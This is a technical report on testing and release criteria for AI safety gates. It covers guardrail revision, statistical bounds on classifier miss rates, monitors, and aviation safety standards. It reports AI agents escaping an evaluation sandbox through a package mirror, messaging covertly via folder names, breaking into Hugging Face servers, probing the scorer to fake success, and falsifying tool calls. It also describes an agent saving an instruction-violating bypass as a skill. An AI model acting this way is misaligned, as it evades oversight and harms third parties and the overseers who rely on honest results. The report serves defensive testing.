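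### Lattice: accepting an update by its total score

*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write and revise guardrails, which are instructions for what a model should flag in a conversation. Starting from 100 labelled conversations, the system simulates dialogues, examines its errors, and then broadens, narrows, merges or deletes guardrails. This reduced the number of guardrails from 23 to six and raised F1 from 82% to 93%. On 652 held-out conversations, F1 was 91%, a drop the researchers partly attribute to overfitting. NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit, reached 87% on the same conversations.

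After deployment, Lattice looks for gaps in its guardrails by comparing them with a general safety check. If only the general check flags a conversation, an attacker model extends it to look for related failures. The model generates possible next messages, keeps the three most promising, and continues for up to ten rounds. On 100 conversations about a different subject, this process found eight gaps, produced 24 test cases and led to five updates. F1 rose from 86% to 93%.

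The search is a good way to turn one near-miss into several cases, but the rule for accepting updates is weaker. Lattice reverts an update if total F1 falls, so an update that catches five new harmful conversations but misses three it used to catch is accepted. For a gate, one of those three could be the upload of customer data. The harness's case-by-case comparison would reveal such losses, and a person should decide whether each one is acceptable.

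The seven-point gain may also be too high. Broadhurst and colleagues mention a held-out set for checking updates, but their published algorithm scores the new guardrails on the same conversations in which it found the gaps. They also do not report retesting on the original subject, so it is unclear whether the updates weakened protection there.

### Retiring and storing cases

Lattice deletes guardrails that never trigger during its simulations. This keeps the set small, but it may also remove guardrails against rare dangers. Deleting a regression case because it has passed for two years would be the same mistake, since regression cases are supposed to pass.

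A team has good reason to retire a case when the system no longer has the component it tests, the requirement has changed, or another case detects the same faults. The team can check for duplicates by planting faults in the gate and comparing which cases detect them. A case that is merely slow can run every night instead of after every change. The owner of the hazard should approve each retirement and record the reason, and the team should archive the retired case because the component may come back.

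A suite of working attacks is also valuable to attackers, especially while some of the faults it exploits are unfixed. The team should encrypt it, restrict and log access, and keep it where neither the agent nor the process that collects training data can reach it. A unique marker in each file lets the team search training data for leaked cases.

The expected verdicts and the scoring code need the same protection. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, and less for the answers.

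### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. As OpenAI describes in its technical report, the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access but could reach a shared package mirror, the arrangement that R1 addresses. The events before the break-in include several warnings:

- **26 May:** Agents in training runs used the mirror to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and an agent using the mirror as a message board.
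- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.
- **5 and 6 July:** After the mirror had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the paths that the agents had used.
- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resumed.
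- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the early events as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some could have triggered an earlier response. In a working life cycle, the observation in May would have become a test case that had to pass before the next evaluation. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board. A finding needs an owner who can turn it into a test and delay the next run until that test passes.

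The July repair shows how a patch can pass its test while the agents can still get out. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed, so a regression case that repeated the old route would probably have passed. The agents later got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. The team cannot rely on any set of variants to include an unknown flaw, but it can test the barrier behind the mirror. In the harness, this test starts with the mirror already under an attacker's control, so it does not depend on how the attacker got in. It tries to connect from the mirror to an outside host and passes only if the firewall blocks the connection.

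Many workloads shared one credential for the mirror, which let agents leave files for one another and later served as a starting point for gaining administrator rights. The July repair removed the credential from new workloads, but two days later agents were communicating again, through folder names instead of file contents. A harness that tests one agent at a time cannot find such a channel. It needs a test in which one session leaves a message in any form the mirror permits, and which passes only if a second session cannot read it.

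Finally, the evaluation lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The company had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, and the production system prompts and automatic review were also missing. Test results for the product therefore did not apply to this environment. A regression suite has to run on every configuration in which the agent operates, including the one used for evaluations.

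### What the replays of the incident can support

OpenAI later applied its current safeguards to the incident. Auto-review, a model that checks an agent's riskier tool calls in Codex before they run, would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is one recorded run). The company also says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning and actions, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

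These results suggest that existing tools could detect the attack. But they come from OpenAI, whose own safeguards are in question, and it calls the auto-review experiments preliminary. In its report, OpenAI does not say how many rollouts it used, how it chose them, or what share it means by "most". No one outside the company has confirmed the claims, since checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that also cover whether a developer's planned countermeasures reliably address the causes.

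OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for either safeguard. According to Wijk and colleagues, the evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. A monitor that raised a false alarm in one of every thousand runs would page staff 20 times over 20,000 runs.

The monitor may also be overfitted to this incident, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring afterward, when it already knew what the attack looked like. If its engineers used these transcripts to improve the monitor, the replay tests it on material it was built to catch. A fairer test would use incidents the engineers had never seen.

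Staff also have to act on alerts. The alert on 27 June reached people who understood where the activity came from, but the run continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, but replaying the monitor does not test whether they would.

As with any replay, the results also cannot show what the agents would have done after a block. They would probably have adapted, since they changed tactics even in response to a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the text that proved success, but held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. They spent days looking for ways to make the result appear legitimate.

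Flagging most actions may not be enough against agents that keep trying. If a reviewer stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. About 700 agents took part in this attack and shared what they learned.

The reliability of the records is also slightly uncertain. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the independent reviewers found falsified tool calls in some transcripts. The two statements may refer to different logs.

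OpenAI's live experiments come closer to testing adaptation. With the production system prompt and the software around the model, its tendency to compromise systems outside the task could drop to less than 1% of the earlier level. This result is also preliminary, and "could drop" describes a favourable case. The report attributes the drop to Codex's set-up in one passage and to ChatGPT's in another.

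### Fresh attacks before each release

When a new gate passes the whole suite, the team knows that the old faults have not returned in the forms the suite stores. This is useful because developers often undo a repair without noticing. Passing does not show that the gate can stop an attacker who adapts, since the stored attacks stay the same however the gate responds. Zhou also warns that fixed sets become outdated as models and their uses change.

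Before a release, people or models therefore need to try new attacks on the new version in the contained harness. They should see the gate's verdicts and be able to change their approach after each block. It makes sense to tell them about recent repairs and ask them to get around those first. OpenAI plans to have its own models test this way continuously, arguing that several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks can together open a gap. It has not published any results yet.

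The incident suggests that testers can find ways around a gate by giving a live agent tasks whose permitted solution they have blocked, and letting it run for as long as it could in deployment. No model had ever solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks (198 of 898), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed by permitted means looked for other means, and were more likely to do so the longer they worked.

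Every successful bypass becomes a new case and goes through the same steps as the dependency on host-c. If nobody finds a bypass, the report should state who attacked the gate, which models they used, how long they spent and what they knew about the gate, because one tester working for an afternoon and a specialist team working for a month can both report "no bypass found".

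## Deciding whether a new version passes

A new version of the gate may block every attack in the suite and still miss others. Before releasing it, the team has to work out how high its miss rate could be, given that result.

### What a clean result rules out

If a gate misses each attack with probability p, it blocks all of n independent attacks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A fairly bad gate can therefore get a clean result by luck. The usual convention is to rule out every miss rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

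**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call p a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents Aegis, a gate that blocked 48 of 48 attacks. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 6.0%, so the result is compatible with a gate that lets through one attack in 17. According to Nian and colleagues, the attacks span seven categories, or about seven attacks each, and the bound for a category of that size is 35%.

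Aegis also blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), with an equal-tailed 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.6%. At 1,000 harmless calls a day, that range means about four to 26 false blocks a day.

Both calculations assume the cases are independent and come from the population of calls the gate will receive in use. Aegis's attacks were hand-picked, so the 6.0% applies only to attacks of the same kind.

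Some published results are based on far fewer cases. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) reports "100% adversarial coverage" for a gate called AgentWarden in front of the model Gemma 4. The test had only eight attacks, which gives an upper bound of 31% on the rate of missed attacks. The model refused four of them without proposing a tool call, so the gate had only four to stop, and the bound for the gate alone is 53%. The same test found no false blocks among 12 harmless tasks, which gives an upper bound of 22% on the false-block rate.

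To show a miss rate below 1%, a team needs 299 attacks without a miss. For 0.1% it needs 2,995.

The bound also loses its meaning if the developers have already repaired the gate on the same cases. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) reports the results before and after repair separately. Its gate for coding agents first flagged 124 of 132 attacks. Three of the other eight could do no harm because of how the sandbox runs commands, so the paper counts 127 as contained, or 96.2%, with an interval of 91.4% to 98.8%. The developers then wrote five rules for the five remaining attacks, and the gate blocked all 132. The interval for this second result, 97.2% to 100%, measures only whether the repairs work, so the first result is the one to use for attacks that the developers haven't seen.

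### Cases that fail only some of the time

Fixed rules need only one run per case, but a classifier's verdict can vary. Suppose the classifier misses a particular case 2% of the time. A single run then passes with a probability of 98%, and even ten runs have only an 18% chance of including a miss. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the team needs k runs, where

**1 − 0.98ᵏ ≥ 0.95, so k ≥ 149**

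Running 1,000 cases 149 times each would take 149,000 classifier calls. The repeats are better used on severe cases and those scoring close to the threshold.

Software teams often rerun a failed test and accept the result if it passes the second time. This is a bad way to test a safety gate, because a case that the classifier misses 30% of the time would pass in 91% of attempts. The report should instead give the share of runs that failed.

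The team also learns nothing about other cases by repeating one. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, none of 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but these were 72 scenarios with ten runs each. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, and 4.1% if the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, because there would then be only 72 independent results. The correct bound is somewhere between these two. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 5.83% in the same evaluation corresponds to 42 successful attacks, which could come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

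### A thousand cases that count as 149

Variants of one attack have a similar problem. Suppose the suite holds 1,000 attacks in 50 families of 20. Members of a family tend to succeed or fail together, and the within-family correlation ρ measures how strongly. At ρ = 0, a miss on one member makes a miss on the others no more likely. At ρ = 1, the gate either blocks the whole family or misses all of it. For N cases in families of m, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information is roughly

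**N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

With ρ = 0.3, this is 1,000 / 6.7, or about 149. (That this equals the number of runs in the previous example is a coincidence.) The correlation changes what a clean result on all 1,000 attacks can show:

| Correlation within families | Equivalent independent cases | Bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

When a version has no failures, the team cannot estimate ρ from its results. The team can use an estimate from earlier versions that did fail, or count each family as one case and accept the cautious figure in the last row. Adding new families would help much more than adding a 21st variant to each existing family.

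For example, *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrails respect what a user has authorised. Its 160 test inputs place each of 40 scenarios in four authorisation contexts, and it warns that the counts refer to "inputs, not independent scenarios". If results from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the 160 inputs would give about as much information as 84 independent ones.

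### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 940. If a team treats these results as two separate samples, the drop of one percentage point looks like noise, because two equally good gates would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

A comparison of the individual cases gives a clearer answer. The new version repairs four cases that the old one got wrong and breaks 14 that it got right. The other 982 have the same result under both versions and say nothing about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 18 changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 14:

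**p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.03**

A split this uneven would be unusual for equally good versions, so the new version is probably worse on cases like these.

The test treats the 18 changes as independent. If all 14 broken cases belong to one family, they may have a single cause, and the p-value exaggerates the evidence for a general decline. The more specific finding is then that the gate no longer handles that family. If the gate is a classifier, some of the 14 may also be chance misses, so both versions are worth rerunning on those cases before debugging.

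A high p-value isn't enough to pass a release. If the new version breaks three cases and repairs none, p is 0.25. The p-value cannot fall below 0.05 until at least six cases have changed, even if all of them got worse, so somebody still has to read the three broken cases.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was a paired comparison of this kind. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Chance cannot explain such a split. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so it is unclear how varied they were.

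Anthropic has also published a comparison of two classifier versions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 others that the old one had caught. This is good evidence of a general improvement, despite the new misses. Across the attacks shared with Anthropic and the held-out ones together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

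### What auto mode's published error rates mean

Few developers publish both error rates and sample sizes for a deployed classifier of tool calls. Anthropic did for auto mode, and its figures show how much the error rate depends on which cases are tested.

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions in which the agent went too far. Nine misses in 52 give a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. The interval is approximate because Anthropic's 6.6% for the first stage does not match any whole number out of 52 (three misses would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), which suggests that Anthropic averaged several runs. The set is small because Anthropic could collect only dangerous actions that somebody caught in a real session, either when an employee refused the action or when somebody flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and they may also be harder for a classifier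 to detect.

To get a larger sample, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them. The interval around this rate is much narrower, at about 4% to 7%, but it can be less useful than a wide interval for real actions because it applies to generated attempts.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in software operations. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which targets the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Ji and colleagues judged 253 resulting actions that changed something.

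| Test of auto mode | Cases | Dangerous actions missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic's agents | 52 | 17% | 8–30% |
| Generated data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4–7% |
| Plainly dangerous commands (the experiment with testers) | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |
| Ambiguous tasks, tested by Ji and colleagues | 253, including harmless actions | 81% | 74–87% |

The differences between the rows are far larger than the sampling error within them. Each row samples a different population, and Anthropic changed the classifier between some of the tests, so the results do not contradict one another, as Ji and colleagues also stress. None of the four rates can be taken as the general miss rate of auto mode. A team that wants to rely on auto mode would have to find out which population its own work resembles, or measure the miss rate on its own sessions.

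Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits inside the project, which are exempt from the classifier. On the remaining 160, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The exemption mattered most when agents had to clean up leftover files and resources. In those tasks, they often edited a state file because the expected command was unavailable, and the gate missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. A release criterion should therefore apply to the whole gate, with the classifier's own rate as additional information.

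### When almost every call is harmless

The false-block rate looks tiny beside the miss rate, but it applies to many more calls. Take a gate with 10,000 calls a day, of which five are dangerous, and Anthropic's rates of 17% and 0.4%:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dangerous calls | about 4 | about 1 |
| 9,995 harmless calls | about 40 | about 9,955 |

About ten of every eleven blocks would be mistakes, although the gate makes the right decision on more than 99% of calls.

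About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", and it may be, but false blocks alone could also produce that figure. By the same arithmetic, a false-block rate of 0.4% per call would put at least one false block in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls.

This is also why the design has two stages. With only the first stage, the example gate would make about 850 false blocks a day. The second stage removes about 810 of them but lets through one additional dangerous call every two days. If each false block takes a minute to resolve, the second stage saves 13.5 hours of work a day. That is worthwhile if the additional missed call overwrites a scratch file, but not if it publishes the customer database.

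Because dangerous calls are rare, measuring the miss rate also takes a lot of labeling. If five in every 10,000 calls are dangerous, someone would have to label about 104,000 randomly chosen calls to find 52 dangerous ones.

### Hard limits and tolerances

Under Maiorano's release rule for the marketing assistant, a version may go out if it passes at least 95% of the safety tests and meets other conditions. The rule rejects a version outright only if its pass rate is below 66.5% (70% of that target), and engineers decide on anything in between. Maiorano justifies the 5% tolerance on the grounds that some requests are borderline.

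For borderline requests this is reasonable. For a gate, however, a 95% rule over 100 attacks would accept five misses even if all five were password uploads. Severe cases therefore need a limit of their own, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. A rule for the coding agent's gate could look like this, with percentages that each team would have to choose for itself:

| Cases | Condition for release |
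|---|---|
| Severe, decided by fixed rules (such as T3) | Every case passes |
| Severe, decided by the classifier | Upper bound on the miss rate below 1%, and a person reviews each miss |
| Other attacks | Upper bound below 5%, and a person reviews each newly broken case |
| Harmless calls from real work | Upper bound on false blocks below 1% |
| Cases that crash or time out | Count as failures |

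The classifier isn't required to pass every case, because that would penalise thorough testing. A classifier that misses one attack in 1,000 will show about six misses in 6,000 runs, and a team could reduce that count just by running fewer tests. If even one miss is unacceptable, the action belongs in the rule layer. Auto mode's "hard denies" for data leaks are an intermediate case, because a classifier still has to recognise the leak.

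A bound allows some misses if the sample is large enough. These three plans all show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence:

| Misses allowed | Attacks needed | Chance that a gate with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The smallest test would reject a very good gate about a quarter of the time, so the extra attacks are often worth running. The team has to choose the plan before the run. If it starts with 299 attacks, sees a miss and extends the test to 473, a bad gate gets two chances to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

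Repeated submissions have the same effect. A gate with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing any one of these plans. If a team submits 20 such versions, each tested on fresh attacks, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The classifier's threshold has to be fixed in advance too, because it can move errors from one column to the other. *Parallax* (2026) tested a gate for agents in two settings. The default blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 harmless calls. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the harmless calls, or 18 of 50. A developer who could quote the attacks from one setting and the harmless calls from the other would appear to have a perfect gate. (The attack figures are also optimistic for new attacks, since the developers had added rules after finding gaps.)

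### Certifying a classifier by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a more formal way to set and check such limits. They observe that laws such as the EU AI Act require acceptable risk without quantifying it. In their procedure, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations over which it must hold, ε. The developer then estimates an upper bound on the failure rate by sampling, and the system is certified only if this bound is no higher than δ.

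For the second stage, Levy and Perl use two existing methods. RoMA examines one input at a time:

1. It creates many random variations of the input within the range ε.
2. For each variation, it records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they don't.
4. From the fitted distribution, it calculates how often a variation would push the wrong answer past a set confidence level.

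The second method, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a gate, the category could be "password uploads" and the variations could be different file names and wordings.

Most of the assumptions are hard for a gate to meet. The variations must be random, and Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside ε, and the sample may miss a narrow range in which the model fails badly. RoMA also needs confidence scores, which a hosted classifier may not supply.

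Scores from language models are especially hard to fit to a normal distribution. When researchers changed single characters in sentences, the scores often failed the test for normality even after transformation. The estimates were still close to the exact counts in one comparison (94.44% against 94.61%), but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer applies. They suggest finding a similar kind of variation that gives normal scores, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. That would change what the certificate covers, so the team would have to check that the new variations still represent the danger it cares about.

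Their worked example, an emergency braking system for cars, uses aviation's limit for the most critical functions, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. They propose Hoeffding's inequality for calculating the required sample in advance. For a margin of t at a confidence of 1 − α, the formula is

**n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)**

With t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, n is about 2 × 10¹⁸, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million samples per second. Fitting a normal curve avoids such numbers by extrapolating to six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. In the comparison that Levy and Perl cite to validate RoMA, its estimates came within one percentage point of the exact values. That accuracy is useful for a rate of 5% but cannot confirm one of 10⁻⁹.

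The method is feasible but wasteful at the error rates of real gates. For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 23,000 samples, while the zero-failure formula needs 459 attacks without a miss to show a rate below 1%. The first stage is more useful for a gate, because a team that has to publish its acceptable miss rate and the range of inputs before testing cannot adjust either to fit the result. Levy and Perl also require a new test against the same δ and ε after every material update.

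### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The problem with the braking example is old. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 34 years, and a change to the software would make the results out of date.

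Butler and Finelli showed that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that developers find and repair during testing, do not remove the need for excessive testing. They also reject the idea of having separate teams write several versions of a program so that a failure of one does no harm while the others work. Two versions that each failed once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent, but experiments cannot confirm independence at such low rates.

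This second objection applies to gates with several layers. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses were independent, only 0.25% of attacks would pass both. If the second classifier misses half of what the first misses, which is plausible for models with similar training data, 2.5% would pass both, ten times as many. A team can measure rates this high directly, unlike a rate of 10⁻⁹, so it should test the classifiers together instead of multiplying their miss rates.

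No published miss rate for a gate's classifier is close to 10⁻⁹. Testing can distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 1%, and a few thousand independent cases can support a claim of 0.1%. A claim of a much lower rate needs another kind of evidence, such as a proof about a fixed rule.

### When the attacker chooses the cases

All these bounds assume that future attacks resemble a random sample of the tested ones, but an attacker who adapts does not pick at random. Suppose a classifier misses one in 1,000 variants of an attack. Someone who can try 3,000 variants has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. The miss rate on that person's next attacks is close to 100%, although the measured 0.1% was correct for random variants.

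The 720 failed attacks on Claude have this limit too. Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result describes only attacks carried over from another model. Anthropic notes this as a sign of fairness, since every model in the test faced unseen attacks. The programmer Willison (2026) responded that he would love to believe the problem solved but wanted more independent confirmation, and he suggested trying an attack that uses a malicious software package.

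Some claims about a gate still hold when attackers adapt to it, including proofs about fixed rules and the claim that the gate blocks the stored attacks. The false-block rate also remains valid because ordinary users are not trying to trigger false blocks, though it can change if their work changes.

A team can also sample attackers instead of attacks. Suppose ten independent red teams each get a week, the same tools and full knowledge of the gate's rules, and none gets through. The zero-failure formula with n = 10 gives an upper bound of 26%, so up to about a quarter of similar teams might succeed within a week. That is a weak bound for ten weeks of expert work, but it doesn't assume that attackers choose their attempts at random, because each team was free to adapt. It applies only if real attackers have no more skill, time or information than the ten teams.

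## Which practices of aviation and industrial safety carry over

No amount of testing could confirm the failure rates that aviation authorities want from flight-control software, so they base approval on evidence about how the developers specified, checked and changed it. The practices behind that evidence come from standards such as DO-178C, for airborne software, and IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in industry. Most of these practices fit a gate's rule layer and test harness well, but nearly all are hard to apply to its classifier.

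### Rigour graded by consequence

DO-178C assigns software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. For each level, developers must demonstrate a set of results, called objectives, such as code that complies with its requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 |
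| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Level A adds only two objectives to level B, one of which is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The bigger difference is in independent checking, which level A requires for 12 more objectives than level B.

A gate's team can grade actions in the same way, with far stricter conditions for publishing customer data than for overwriting a scratch file. Code that serves every action, such as the code that checks whether a session is authenticated, has to meet the strictest grade. The grade can also rise without any change to the gate. If the coding agent gains access to a payment system, evidence that was enough for repository work may no longer be enough.

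IEC 61508 grades the protective function itself. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of tolerable failure rates:

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

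A gate that faces five dangerous calls a day belongs in the last column. At the 17% miss rate Anthropic measured on real actions, it would miss 0.035 calls an hour, about 3,500 times the limit for SIL 1. To get below that limit, it could miss at most one dangerous call in about 21,000. Showing this would take more than 60,000 independent attacks without a miss.

Even then, the team shouldn't claim a safety integrity level (SIL). Engineers calculate the failure rates for each level from random hardware failures, and the standard prescribes development methods for software at each level. Neither approach fits a classifier. It fails often enough to measure, but its failures aren't random because an attacker can choose when they happen.

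Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels (SILs) in the levels that AI companies define for their models, though they note safety engineers' long-standing reservations about SILs. A SIL specifies how reliable a protection must be, while the companies' levels rate how dangerous a model's abilities are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. A gate needs both gradings, because the same failure to block can do more damage when the model is skilled at hacking.

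### Independent checking

In DO-178C, a check is independent if someone other than the item's author does it. In IEC 61508, the assessor must be an independent person, then someone from an independent department, and finally an independent organisation as the safety integrity level rises.

With R1, for example, a developer who thinks the rule covers only the first host will write code that ignores redirects, and probably tests that ignore them too, so the tests will pass. A second person who writes the tests from the requirement, without looking at the code, may read the requirement differently. Language models need the same separation, because a model that writes both the rule and the tests can repeat the same misreading in both.

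Within a company, independence also depends on whether reviewers can disagree without fear of losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, argues that the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism. It says the dismissals left colleagues afraid. OpenAI replied that the dismissed researchers had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public statements don't settle who is right. An internal reviewer at a safety gate is not independent in practice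 if they report to the person with the release deadline.

### Qualifying the harness and the judge

Developers of airborne software must qualify a tool, as described in DO-330, before they may rely on its output without checking it separately. The effort this takes depends on the damage a faulty tool could do. A tool that generates code can put an error into the product, and for level A software it has to meet the strictest of five tool qualification levels. A tool that only tests the code can at worst overlook an error, so it usually falls into the lowest level.

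By this logic, a compiler that turns written policies into gate rules needs stricter checks than the harness that tests those rules. The harness still needs testing to confirm that it catches planted faults of realistic size.

Qualification can also lapse. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, sets out the three cases that DO-330 distinguishes:

- If the tool, its environment and its operating requirements are all unchanged, the qualification stands.
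- If only the environment has changed, it stands if the developer demonstrates that the new environment is equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, the developer analyses the impact and requalifies whatever the change affects.

The burden of proof is on the developer, which is a useful default for a judge model because its provider may update it without changing its name. A team can check for such updates by running a fixed set of cases with known answers at the start of each test session.

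A judge model fits DO-330 poorly in another respect. Engineers expect a qualified tool to give the right result within its stated use, whereas a judge always has an error rate. It makes more sense to treat it as an imperfect measuring instrument and correct for its errors. Let s be the share of bad results that the judge flags, f the share of good results that it wrongly flags, and q the share that it flags overall. The true share of bad results, p, then follows from

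**q = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f)**

Suppose a judge reviews the summaries that the gate writes for human approvers. On known cases, it flags 90% of the misleading summaries and 5% of the fair ones. If it flags 9% of the summaries in a test run, correcting for these error rates gives a true share of misleading summaries of about 4.7%, so more than half of the flags are mistakes. The correction estimates the overall share but can't show which flags are wrong. It also fails if an attacker can write text that changes how the judge behaves.

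### Configuration control and retest triggers

Configuration control means a team can name every item in a released product, rebuild the product, and show who approved each change since the last release. For a gate, the items are those whose versions appear in the decision record. If the gate uses a hosted model, the team can record the model's version but cannot archive the model, so it may be impossible to rebuild an earlier version of the gate.

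An agent can also change its own configuration. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes an incident with an open-source agent that saved skills it had written for later use. The agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task, used it despite an instruction not to, and saved the bypass as a skill. Later rounds of automatic refinement improved the bypass. The guarded system now differed from the one its developers had tested, even though they had not released a new version. Saved skills and memories should therefore be under configuration control and reviewed before they persist.

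When something changes, aviation developers analyse which parts of the software it could affect and retest those. This works for fixed rules, because a developer can find all the code that depends on a changed line. Retraining a classifier can alter its verdict on any input, so nobody can show that some of its cases are unaffected. A list of triggers for the coding agent's gate could look like this:

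| Change | Tests to run before release |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule or formula | All combinations of the facts, the rule's regression cases, a comparison of what the old and new policies permit, and a replay of recent calls to find false blocks |
| Approved list or permissions | A comparison of what the new list permits, plus cases for each added host |
| Classifier model or prompt | Every classifier case, with repeats for severe ones; both error rates on the assembled gate; held-out families; fresh attacks |
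| Classifier threshold | Both error rates, recalculated from stored scores; then the severe cases on the assembled gate |
| Guarded model, its instructions or saved skills | Live runs and fresh attacks, because the new agent may propose calls that no recording contains |
| New tool or integration | Hazard analysis, a new count of paths around the gate, and cases for the tool |
| Sandbox, network or enforcement point | Tests of the deployed path, fault injection and a supervised escape attempt |
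| Logging | A full-disk test and the reconstruction of sampled decisions |
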